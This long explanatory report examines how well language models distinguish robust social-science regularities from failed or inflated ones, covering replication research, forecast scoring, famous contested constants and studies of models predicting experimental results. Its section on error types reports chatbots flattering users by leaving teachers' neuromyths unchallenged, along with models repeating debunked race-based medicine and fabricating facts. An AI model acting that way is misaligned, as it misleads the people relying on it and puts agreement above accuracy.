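# How reliably AI systems tell established regularities from plausible false ones

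## What an established regularity is and how judgements about it are scored

A regularity is a claimed general pattern in nature, minds or societies, such as a law, a threshold, a cycle or an average effect. Many regularities contain a constant, a specific number that gives the size of a ratio or the position of a threshold. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, readily state regularities because people ask them questions such as how long a habit takes to form or how many protesters it takes to topple a government. Some of the patterns they state have survived decades of testing, some were published but later failed, and some were never found by anyone. This report examines how reliably these systems can tell these kinds of pattern apart.

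Suppose a user asks a chatbot how big a protest movement has to be to win, and it answers that no government survives once 3.5% of the population takes to the streets. Chenoweth, the Harvard political scientist whose research made the figure famous, calls it a tendency rather than a law. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes it as a statistic about peak participation in a sample of past movements. One movement, in Bahrain between 2011 and 2014, appears to have failed with more than 6% of the population taking part, and most of the mass nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5%. The chatbot's figure is real, but its answer is wrong because it presents a tendency as a law.

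### What each kind of claim needs

An established regularity is one that has held in new data and under other reasonable analyses, within stated limits. How much work that takes depends on the kind of claim. The claims in this table are illustrations, and some are disputed.

| Kind | A claim of this kind | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | Small-group tutoring raises test scores | The same direction in fresh samples, and a size that stays inside a stated range |
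| Threshold | No government survives once 3.5% of the population protests | Enough cases on both sides of the line, and a jump there instead of a smooth rise |
| Ratio | A loss hurts about twice as much as an equal gain pleases | The same quotient from different measures and different populations |
| Cycle | Economies boom and slump every so many years | Several complete turns, with a period that random drift would rarely produce |
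| Scaling relation | Doubling a city's population more than doubles its patents | One exponent across a wide range of sizes, and under other definitions of a city |
| Trend | Wars have grown rarer over the centuries | One measure throughout, a start date nobody picked for effect, and later years that continue the pattern |

Most of the difficulty comes from specific numbers. Chenoweth still finds that protest movements with large peak turnout succeed more often. It is much harder to establish that something special happens at 3.5% of the population, because few movements have come close to that threshold, whether above or below it.

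In experiments on AI systems, too, the direction of an effect can persist when measured values change. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) describes simulated populations of language-model agents that decide whether to give to one another. A report about an agent's current partner reduced giving across successive versions of the model. The rate of giving without any report, however, rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name had not changed.

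### Replication, reproduction and robustness

"Held up" can mean several things. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) distinguishes three checks. Reproduction repeats the same analysis on the same data. Robustness testing checks whether other reasonable analyses of those data give the same result. Replication tests the same claim in new data.

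A survey of 2,000 workers might find that people with long commutes report being less happy. To reproduce the finding, a second team runs the original code on the original answers. If the result differs, somebody made a mistake or the published description leaves out a step. To test robustness, the team might adjust for income or leave out part-timers. If the result disappears, it depended on a choice the first team happened to make. To replicate the finding, the team surveys other workers. Failure to replicate suggests that the first result was due to chance or does not apply beyond the people in the first sample.

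Researchers use "reproduction" and "replication" inconsistently. The center, an American nonprofit, admits that its "Reproducibility projects" were replications, because they collected new data. *Understanding Replications and Reproductions*, a guide from FORRT, a network for training in open research, notes that disciplines use the two words differently. A reader who sees "reproduced" in an abstract therefore cannot tell from the word alone which check was done, and neither can a model trained on such abstracts.

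In practice, a finding that passes one check may fail another. The largest body of evidence on this is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which 865 researchers examined claims from the social and behavioural sciences. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that the different measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related. About half of the papers tested by replication were replicated successfully. The typical effect size, which is the strength of a difference or association on a common scale (here the correlation coefficient), fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome and one of 0.10 for 1%, so the practical loss is larger than the two coefficients suggest.

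Whether a replication succeeded depends on the measure of success chosen. The usual criterion is a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, but *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (2026) notes that SCORE reported 13 measures, none of which researchers accept as best for every case. Any score for a model's judgement of findings therefore also depends on this choice.

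### Three ways for a model to be wrong

A false regularity can reach a user by three routes, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

An inherited error is a false claim that a model repeats because its sources state it. One example is the common belief that a habit takes 21 days to form. Spencer Greenberg, of the website Clearer Thinking, traces the number to what was probably a plastic surgeon's anecdote, but a model trained on many texts that state it is likely to repeat it. A more serious example comes from medicine. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested four commercial models and found that they repeated debunked beliefs about race. Telling a model not to answer when it is unsure will not help much, because its sources may contain nothing that lowers its confidence in the claim. It needs better or newer information,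 especially about which findings have since failed, and it has to use that information in its answers. ChatGPT failed to flag retracted and discredited articles when researchers asked it to evaluate their quality, according to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*.

Fabrication means producing a claim, number or reference that appears in no source. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, give the example of a user who asks about a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist and gets a description of its unusual collection of novels. They name abstention, in which the model declines to answer, as the remedy. A fair test has to allow abstention. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a benchmark on Saudi and European data protection law, always lets the model reply that no such article exists, so it is never forced to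 make one up. Its scoring also distinguishes article numbers that the law never had from articles that the legislature has repealed. A failed finding is like a repealed article in that sources did once report it.

The common word "hallucination" blurs the difference between repeating a false claim and making one up. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, applies it to any plausible output with fabricated or inaccurate content. Bang and colleagues restrict it to output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text it was given, so by their definition a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is not hallucinating. The narrow definition is more useful for choosing a remedy, but outsiders often cannot apply it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that, for several popular question sets, nobody has generally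 shown that the answers were in the training data. So when a chatbot gives a wrong constant, it can be hard to tell whether it repeated an error from its training data or made the number up.

Overgeneralisation is the statement of a finding more broadly than its evidence allows. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts behind them. They looked for three changes:

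- a count or proportion disappears, so that a result about some patients becomes a result about patients;
- the past tense becomes the present, so that what happened in one sample becomes what happens;
- a description becomes a recommendation.

The chatbot's answer about protests made the second change, from "has withstood" to "survives". Missing knowledge cannot explain these errors, since each model had the text, and abstention would only mean no summary. Asking for accuracy increased overgeneralisation on average. With medical abstracts, DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% under a plain request to 67% under a request to avoid inaccuracies, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the original wording, not whether the original was itself too broad. To catch this error, somebody has to compare the summary with the source. Readers may get little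 warning from the model, since *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated scientific conclusions and unqualified general statements higher than both laypeople and scientists did.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, also affects these judgements. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths*, tested three free chatbots on 20 popular myths about the brain, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Asked directly whether each myth was true, the chatbots erred 26 to 27% of the time, compared with 40 to 60% for teachers in most earlier studies. When the same myths were embedded in a teacher's request for lesson ideas, the chatbots left 51 to 66% of them unchallenged. Asking for scientific evidence barely helped, but telling the chatbots to correct unsupported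 assumptions lowered the rate to between 14 and 24%. The chatbots could evidently recognise many of the myths, so a test that only asks "true or false?" will overstate how well a model protects its users.

False precision means giving a number more exactly than the evidence supports. It matters when models read numbers as well as when they produce them. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes experiments in which models gave more weight to a source once it quoted statistics, and mathematically impossible statistics had about 74% of the effect of valid ones.

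### Scoring a judgement

The simplest score is the share of correct answers, but it overstates a model's ability because guessing also gets some answers right. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* reports a study in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues gave ChatGPT more than 700 hypotheses from published papers and asked whether research had supported each one. In 2025 it was right 80% of the time. Guessing would have got 50%, so the model covered 30 of the 50 points between guessing and a perfect score, or 60%. True-or-false answers also don't show how sure the model was, which matters most to a reader deciding whether to rely on a finding.

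Researchers therefore ask for probabilities and assess two properties. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Calibration is whether, for example, claims given a probability of 70% are true about 70% of the time. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false) across all claims, and lower scores are better.

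Suppose ten claims go to replication and five succeed.

| Forecast | Sum of squared gaps | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every claim | 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% for every claim | 5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 = 4.10 | 0.41 |
| 70% or 30%, on the right side eight times | 8 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.70 | 0.17 |

A forecaster who says 50% for every claim is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the forecasts don't separate claims that replicate from those that don't. Saying 90% for every claim discriminates no better and is also overconfident. The forecast is 0.40 too high, which adds 0.40 squared, or 0.16, to the score and raises it from 0.25 to 0.41. The forecaster in the last row can tell claims apart. If one of the two mistakes is among the claims given 70% and the other is among those given 30%, then four of the first five claims replicate (80%) and one of the other five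 does (20%). This forecaster was therefore slightly underconfident, and saying 80% and 20% would have scored 0.16.

The baseline of 0.25 applies when about half the claims in a set are true. If 80% were true, a forecaster could answer 80% every time and score 0.16 without reading any papers. A Brier score therefore means little without the share of true claims in the set. That share has been close to half in the Center for Open Science's public contest for automated predictions of replication. The organisers treat a score of 0.25 as equivalent to having no information, and would call such predictions a viable way to assess research only if scores were consistently below 0.20.

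A score is not useful if the model has already seen the answers, a problem called contamination. Bang and colleagues judge that contamination has made TruthfulQA, a well-known set of questions about popular misconceptions, too easy. Their own benchmark generates new questions for each evaluation. For tests about replications, the safest claims to use are those whose replication results nobody has published yet.

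People who accept these definitions still disagree about how far to trust the models. Some think models already judge findings well enough to be useful. Others say models produce what sounds right, whether or not anyone has found it. Still others would rely on checks outside the model, however good its judgement becomes.

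## How well claimed social laws have held up

When SCORE, a DARPA-funded programme, retested published social and behavioural science, about half the papers failed to replicate. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, which covers 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replications found a statistically significant effect with the original pattern for 151 claims (55%). Some papers contributed several claims, and when each paper counts once the rate is 49%. For another 40% of papers the replication found no significant effect, and for almost 10% it found a significant effect that ran against the original pattern.

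Small replications explain few of these failures. If the original effect sizes had been right, the typical replication would have had a 99.6% chance of detecting the effect. The new estimate was lower than the original in 80% of papers, so the typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Part of the drop comes from how SCORE chose its claims. It took only positive results, and some of those reach statistical significance by luck.

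No discipline stands out as reliable. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education contributed only 13 papers, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The sample contains no null results or qualitative research, and it leans towards studies that were feasible to repeat.

A paper passes the most lenient of SCORE's 13 measures if the original and new results, pooled together, show an effect that differs from zero. About 75% of papers pass, partly because the pooled result includes the original success. A paper passes the strictest measure if the original estimate falls inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the new data, and 29% do. Large replications have narrow intervals, so an original study that got the direction right but the size wrong will usually fail.

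### Checks on the original data

Attempts to reproduce results from existing data also turn up problems, when they are possible at all. Authors had made their data available for only 24% of the 600 papers SCORE examined for reproduction. The Center for Open Science reports that analysts reproduced the published numbers exactly for 54% of the 143 papers tested, and at least approximately for 74%. "Approximately" meant within 15% of the original figures, or within 0.05 for a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no effect. The 74% figure rose to 91% where authors had shared both data and code, and fell to 38% where analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census.

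Data sharing differs sharply between fields. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, found data for 54% of political science papers and 39% of economics papers, but only 3% of education papers. Education has the highest replication rate in SCORE but the least data available for checking the original calculations.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports reanalyses of the data behind 100 published claims. At least five analysts per study worked independently, each making their own reasonable decisions about the analysis. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or nothing conclusive in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%. Effect sizes agreed much less often, with only 34% of reanalyses landing within 0.05 standard deviations of the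 original effect and 57% within 0.2.

Analysts who start from the same data usually agree about the direction of an effect but often disagree about its size, which matters for anyone who asks a chatbot for a constant.

### What one replication can settle

A failed replication is weaker evidence against a claim than it sounds. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) tested several of the measures of success under conditions that matched SCORE's data, where the median sample was 218 in the original studies and 556 in the replications. When the true correlation was 0.1, about what SCORE's replications typically found, the usual criterion of two significant results in the same direction worked well only with about 2,200 people in the replication. They concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to show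 whether a finding replicated. They still recommend only one measure, a test of whether the two effects are nearly equal, and only when both samples exceed about 2,000.

They preferred to estimate the size of the effect from both studies combined. Across 225 pairs of studies, the average correlation was 0.30 in the originals, 0.15 in the replications and roughly 0.20 in the combined estimates. Depending on the method, they could reject "no effect" in 59% to 81% of pairs. The 81% figure deserves little weight, because the method behind it found an effect in up to 73% of simulated cases where none existed. The method that van Aert and colleagues rate best rejected "no effect" in 73% of pairs.

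The researchers also calculated which of four effect sizes was most probable for 211 of the pairs. The evidence clearly favored no effect in 21% of pairs, a small effect in 22%, a medium one in 21% and a large one in 13%. It was inconclusive in the remaining 23%. Perhaps a fifth of these findings therefore reflect no effect, and many of the others that could be classified are real effects that the first study overstated, so SCORE's record does not mean that half of social science is false.

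Much of the trouble comes from weak original evidence. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimated how often a result with a given p-value would be significant again in a second study of the same size. At p = 0.05, the conventional threshold for publication, the chance is between 10% and 25% across experimental economics, psychology and social science. In experimental economics, the best of the three, a result at p = 0.01 has only a 40% chance. An 80% chance requires a p-value below 0.00006, which about one in six findings had.

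Low statistical power explains these figures. A small study can reach significance only when its estimate happens to be large, so significant estimates from small studies are mostly too big. Publication bias, the usual explanation, cannot account for the figures, because journals that favour significant results change how many findings appear at each p-value, and the estimate behind the figures already takes the p-value as given.

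Vu and Faridani also calculated how much a single replication should change a reader's beliefs. For an economics experiment with p = 0.05 and a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero, a successful replication cuts that chance to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%, because real but modest effects often fail such tests. Anyone grading a language model on whether it can identify findings that failed to replicate should therefore consider that the failed replication may itself be unreliable.

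### Constants that came out of a calculation

Most of SCORE's claims describe a single effect from a single paper. The regularities people quote in books and talks tend to be broader and to have a name and a number, and some of those numbers were not based on measurement.

In 2005 Barbara Fredrickson, a psychologist, and Marcial Losada, who had run a laboratory for studying business meetings, announced that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by at least 2.9013 to 1. They applied the figure to individuals, couples and groups of any size. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, traced it back through three papers:

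1. Losada observed 60 business teams of eight people and counted the strong correlations between members' behaviour over a meeting. High-performing teams averaged 32, middling teams 22 and poor teams 18.
2. He treated this count as the main control parameter of the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of how heated fluid circulates. For the model's other two constants he kept 10 and 8/3, values that a geophysicist had chosen for illustration in 1962.
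3. Losada and a co-author, Heaphy, then tied the count to emotions with a formula: positivity ratio = (count − 16 − 1) ÷ 8/3. The 16 was the starting value of their simulation.
4. Fredrickson and Losada entered the point at which the fluid model turns chaotic, 24.7368. Subtracting 17 and dividing by 8/3 gives 2.9013.

Each step is arbitrary. Nobody had shown that emotions follow the equations that describe a fluid, and the starting value of a simulation should not appear in a formula about its long-run behaviour. If the geophysicist had picked 16 instead of 10, the same steps would have produced a critical ratio of 4.17.

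The 2005 paper also reported that students classed as flourishing had an average ratio of 3.2, while the others averaged 2.3. Averages on either side of 2.9 can't show whether flourishing jumps at that ratio, because a steady rise could also produce them. The raw data no longer exist, so Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014), in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, used the published statistics to estimate that about 36% of the students who were not flourishing had ratios above the supposed threshold.

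Fredrickson and Losada withdrew the mathematical model. Fredrickson still argued that the existence of tipping points deserved further testing, and she pointed to newer studies in which the benefits of positive emotion did not rise in a straight line. Brown and colleagues reanalysed two of those datasets and found a slight curve in each, but the curves mostly disappeared when they measured positivity as a share of all emotions instead of a ratio of positive to negative ones. They did not dispute the weaker claim that a higher ratio usually goes with a better life.

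Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) reported in *Positive Psychology and Romantic Scientism* that the original paper had more than 350 scholarly citations before their critique, and that dozens of popular books had presented the ratio as a major finding. Discover's *Positivity*, a commentary on the dispute, urged Fredrickson to retract the whole paper because it would otherwise remain in the literature as probably the most cited work on the subject. A language model trained on this literature will be exposed to the claim in many places with no refutation alongside it.

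Dunbar's number has a more respectable origin, and its problem is subtler. In the early 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared primates and found that those with a larger neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, live in larger groups. He fitted a line through the logarithms of the two quantities:

log(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log(neocortex ratio)

The human neocortex ratio is about 4.1, which gives a predicted group size of 148 people. Dunbar's 95% interval ran from about 100 to 231, but people usually leave it out when they repeat the popular claim that a person can maintain about 150 stable relationships. No other primate has a ratio as high as the human one, so the prediction extrapolates beyond the data used to fit the line.

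Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind re-estimated the number in *'Dunbar's Number' Deconstructed* (2021), using newer data and methods that allow for shared ancestry, since closely related species are not independent pieces of evidence. One family of methods gave average group sizes of 69 to 109, and the other gave 16 to 42. The 95% intervals were very wide, at 4–520 and 2–336. Both contain 150, so Dunbar's number could still be right, but almost any other group size would also fit, and primate brain data cannot determine which is correct.

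Dunbar replied that the new analysis used unsuitable statistics and should have compared humans with apes, which follow their own trend line. He also argued that the evidence for the number no longer depends on brain size, because counts of human groups and personal networks have repeatedly come out close to it. A study of Christmas card lists that he wrote with Russell Hill found an average maximum network of 153.5 people. This second argument is stronger, but it changes what the number means, because an average from card lists describes how many ties some people keep, not a limit set by the brain. The number also depends on which ties count. The anthropologist Russell Bernard and the oceanographer Peter Killworth used a looser definition of knowing someone and estimated about 290.

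### Thresholds read off a few cases

The 90% debt threshold comes from *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), in which Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff sorted the post-war years of 20 advanced economies into four bands by public debt relative to national income. They reported similar average growth in the middle bands and much lower growth in the top one, where debt exceeded 90%. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the result to support spending cuts.

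Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, could not reproduce the published growth averages for countries with high public debt from public data, and he obtained the original spreadsheet. He, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published corrected averages in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013).

| Public debt as a share of GDP | Average growth, Reinhart and Rogoff | Average growth, Herndon, Ash and Pollin |
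|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% |

The well-known spreadsheet error, a formula that skipped five countries, accounts for only 0.3 percentage points in the top band, where debt was above 90% of GDP. Two other problems distorted the result more. The calculation left out some early post-war years when Australia, Canada and New Zealand had high debt and decent growth. It also gave every country equal weight, regardless of how many years it had spent above 90%. New Zealand's one remaining year, with growth of −7.6%, therefore counted as much as Britain's 19 years, which averaged 2.4%.

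Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error. They denied leaving out data selectively and defended the weighting as a way to stop one long episode from dominating. They also pointed out, correctly, that growth is still lower above 90% in the corrected figures, by a full percentage point compared with the next band. But the sharp drop disappeared. They had chosen 90% as the edge of a band, and no test had located a break there. Chudik, Mohaddes, Pesaran and Raissi later looked for a threshold in 40 countries, in *Is There a Debt-Threshold Effect on Output Growth?* (2017), and found none that applied to countries in general. The averages also don't show whether debt slows growth, since a slump shrinks national income and so raises the debt ratio.

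The 3.5% protest rule has a similar structure, but its author was much more cautious. Chenoweth and the political scientist Maria Stephan had assembled a dataset of violent and nonviolent campaigns since 1900. When Chenoweth looked at peak participation, no campaign that had drawn in at least 3.5% of the population had failed. The figure is the lowest participation level above which every campaign in the sample happened to succeed. A single additional failure can raise that threshold, and a Bahraini movement that apparently failed with over 6% participation did so.

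A perfect record is weaker evidence when it covers only a few cases. Suppose 20 campaigns had passed the threshold and all had won. That record could not rule out a true failure rate of 14%, or about one in seven, because 20 campaigns with that failure rate would still all win about 5% of the time.

Chenoweth gives other warnings about applying the rule. The campaigns in the data wanted to bring down a government or win independence, so the figure is weak evidence about movements for a new climate policy or a higher minimum wage. Peak turnout is also only one factor in success, alongside organisation, momentum and defections from the ruler's side, and a crowd that large may be a sign that a movement has already won over much of the country. None of the past movements was aiming for 3.5%, so organisers who now treat it as a target could turn out that many people for a day without building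 whatever made earlier crowds effective.

### Relations that held

Some social regularities have survived decades of this kind of scrutiny. The best known is the gravity relation in trade, which Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist, put to the data in 1962. Trade between two countries rises with the size of both economies and falls with the distance between them:

trade = constant × (economy A × economy B) ÷ distance^θ

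The gravity equation of trade is named for its likeness to Newton's law, so, like the positivity ratio, it has a link to physics. Unlike the positivity ratio's parameters, however, its exponents did not come from physics. Economists estimated them from trade records, and repeated this for other periods, countries and goods. They later showed that several quite different theories of trade lead to an equation of this form.

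Studies have very consistently found that trade falls with distance, but their estimates of how much it falls vary widely. Anne-Célia Disdier and Keith Head collected 1,467 estimates of θ from 103 papers for *The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade* (2008). The mean was about 0.9, which means that doubling the distance cuts trade by 46%. Ninety percent of the estimates lay between 0.28, a cut of 18%, and 1.55, a cut of 66%. Some of the spread is real variation between times and places, and some comes from method. In *The Log of Gravity* (2006), João Santos Silva and Silvana Tenreyro got a θ of roughly 1.2 with the standard technique and 0.8 with one that handles uneven data better, from the same trade figures.

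Okun's law, which links unemployment to economic output, has a similar record. In *Okun's Law: Fit at 50?* (2013), Laurence Ball, Daniel Leigh and Prakash Loungani tested it on the United States since 1948 and on 20 advanced economies since 1980. They found a strong and stable relation in most countries, and it changed little during the 2008 financial crisis. But the coefficient differs greatly between countries. When output falls 1% below its trend, unemployment rises by about 0.15 percentage points in Japan and about 0.85 in Spain.

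A chatbot that answers "distance reduces trade" or "recessions raise unemployment" is stating a well-supported regularity. If it gives a single exponent or coefficient for the effect without naming a country or a range, it presents that number as a constant, which is doubtful.

### What separates the two groups

The clearest difference is that the positivity ratio, the debt threshold and the protest rule each involve a change at a particular value, and Dunbar's number is an upper limit, while gravity and Okun's law describe slopes. Estimating a slope uses every observation, but identifying a threshold depends on the few observations near it, so a handful of miscounted or unusual cases can make one appear or disappear.

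The laws that held also rest on far more independent evidence, gathered by people with no stake in a particular answer. Their constants came from the range of cases the laws are applied to, and researchers expected those constants to vary. The positivity ratio, by contrast, was stated to five significant figures, with no allowance for age, culture or circumstances. Such precision in a claim about human behaviour is a fair reason for suspicion even before anyone checks the derivation.

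The comparison is somewhat unfair, though. Gravity counts as a success because economists use it to predict a direction and a rough size. If someone had announced in 1962 that θ was exactly 0.9 everywhere, the law would now count as a failure. Most of the failed laws have a weaker version that survives: happier people tend to do better, larger protests tend to win more often, and high debt tends to accompany slower growth. In each case, the constant failed. SCORE's reanalyses show the same pattern in a larger and less selective sample, with agreement on conclusions far more common than agreement on numbers.

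Six cases cannot establish which features matter. They are included because they are famous, and the failures are famous partly because they failed so spectacularly. Every threshold in the set also had thin evidence behind it, while both slopes had plenty, so the cases cannot separate the effect of a claim's shape from the effect of the amount of evidence. There is at least systematic support for the amount of evidence mattering, since Vu and Faridani found that differences in typical sample size largely account for the differences in replicability between literatures.

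The Phillips curve is a well-known regularity that broke down. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low, using data from 1861 to 1957. Governments began to treat this as a trade-off in which they could accept a little more inflation for a little less unemployment. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted this in the late 1960s, arguing that workers who come to expect inflation will build it into their wage demands. A regularity can pass every check on past data and still fail once people start to act on it. A protest movement that plans its campaign around the 3.5% figure runs the same risk.

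SCORE's 49% also isn't a base rate for laws like these. Its sample consists of particular findings from prominent journals, and most of those findings have no name or following. Nobody has tested a random sample of the "laws" that circulate in textbooks, talks and chatbot answers, so the share that would hold up is unknown.

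## The case that models can tell sound findings from false ones

Specialists had to rebuild the calculations behind the positivity ratio and the 90% debt threshold line by line to find what was wrong with them. Optimists about language models think that models could do much of the sorting of sound findings from false ones without such checks, because they are trained on far more research than any specialist could read.

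Their argument starts with the many clues a scientific literature contains about its own reliability. Papers give their sample sizes, later papers mention that an effect was hard to find again, and reviews report smaller averages than the first studies did. A model learns by predicting text, and it can better predict a paper's results section from its methods section if it has absorbed which kinds of treatment usually work, on whom, and by how much. No single researcher reads widely enough to pick this up. The model doesn't need to understand why a treatment works, and nobody needs to have written down a rule about which results tend to hold.

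If the argument is right, models should predict the results of studies that were not in their training data about as well as experts do, and training on more experiments should improve their predictions for unfamiliar ones. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, provides some evidence for the second prediction. Models given extra training on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments made better predictions for entirely new studies.

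### Early comparisons with experts

BrainBench was one of the first tests to compare models with scientists. Luo and colleagues took abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and altered the results, for example by changing "increase" to "decrease", but left the background and methods unchanged. Neuroscientists identified the correct version 63.4% of the time and language models 81.4%, according to the summary by Richter and colleagues. Guessing would get 50%. The models included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are weak by current standards.

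However, the correct answer on BrainBench is whichever version the journal published, so a model scores a point for choosing it even if the finding later fails to replicate.

A comparison between language models and researchers has a different weakness. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked 119 researchers, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 to forecast 24 effects from a large experiment on how people judge colleagues who show anger at work. GPT-4's averaged forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, the researchers' at 0.87 and GPT-3.5's at 0.07. The experiment retested an earlier finding that anger earns men status but provokes a backlash against women. The researchers expected to see that bias, but it did not reliably appear. Their correlation was still high because most of the variation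 in the results was between the six traits that people rated, such as warmth and dominance, and had little to do with gender. A forecaster could therefore score 0.87 and still be wrong about the regularity being tested, so GPT-4's 0.89 doesn't show that it avoided this mistake.

### Seventy survey experiments

The most thorough test of the optimistic view appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues assembled 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, filing their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only what worked.

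In a typical experiment of this kind, some people read a message about, say, climate policy, others don't, and everyone then answers the same questions. The researchers had GPT-4 go through the same procedure:

1. They gave it a description of a hypothetical American.
2. They added the material that people in one condition had seen, together with the survey question, and asked how this person would answer.
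3. They repeated this for other hypothetical people and for the other conditions.
4. They compared the simulated answers across conditions. The difference was the predicted effect.

The predicted effect of a message is the difference between GPT-4's simulated responses in the two conditions, rather than GPT-4's direct answer about whether the message would work. Any error that affects both conditions equally therefore cancels out. If the simulated Americans all rate a policy ten points too favorably, the predicted effect of a message about it does not change.

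This may be why the method can do well when simulated opinion polls do badly. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that artificial respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Lifelike answers are also not evidence of good predictions, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues, so simulated effects have to be compared with real ones.

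In the *Nature* study, the simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects, a slightly different number than in the *Nature* study. A correlation of 0.85 means the predictions account for about 72% of the variation in the results.

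GPT-4 might have memorised some of these results, so the researchers looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted by the time its training data ended. The correlation remained high, at 0.90 in the working paper. In an interview for *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), Hewitt said that many people would have expected the model to fail on new experiments. Predictions from open-weight models also correlated strongly with the results. This makes the finding easier to check, because anyone can download and keep those models, whereas OpenAI can change or withdraw GPT-4.

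The sizes of the effects were much less accurate. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Estimates can be wrong in this way and still correlate perfectly with the real effects. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is 1, but the squared errors add up to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, the same total as predicting no effect for every message. The model's ranking would be very useful to a campaign choosing between messages. But its estimates would be no more accurate than zeros until someone halved them, and knowing that halving is right requires results from similar experiments on people.

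The inflation could come from the published literature. The typical correlation in SCORE's replications was less than half that in the original studies, so a model that learned to expect published effect sizes would overestimate by at least as much as GPT-4 did. This is speculation, though, and simulated people who are too alike might produce the same error.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large trials that compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower there, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The treatments in a megastudy often aim at the same outcome, so it helps a forecaster less to know that some outcomes are easier to change than others. Forecasting these effects is therefore probably closer to telling a sound claim from a plausible rival.

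Bickley found that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts produced more accurate predictions than either did alone. This is good evidence that models can tell sound findings from false ones, because combining two forecasts helps most when they make different mistakes. GPT-4 and the human forecasters apparently each had information the other lacked.

All 70 experiments were surveys of Americans, and the model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. The results provide little evidence about whether it could predict a wage policy in Kenya or a protest in Bahrain.

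### Forecasts of economics trials

Newer models are harder to test, as Hewitt told Miller, because they have seen more recent studies and many can search the web. Vivalt (2026) dealt with both problems in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* by disabling web access and using only papers whose results became public after a model's training data ended. Six models read economists' registered plans for their studies, almost all of which were randomised trials. The models forecast each effect directly, with a range, instead of simulating participants.

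The table compares errors on 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Lower scores are better. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies between people.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.0400 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
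| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

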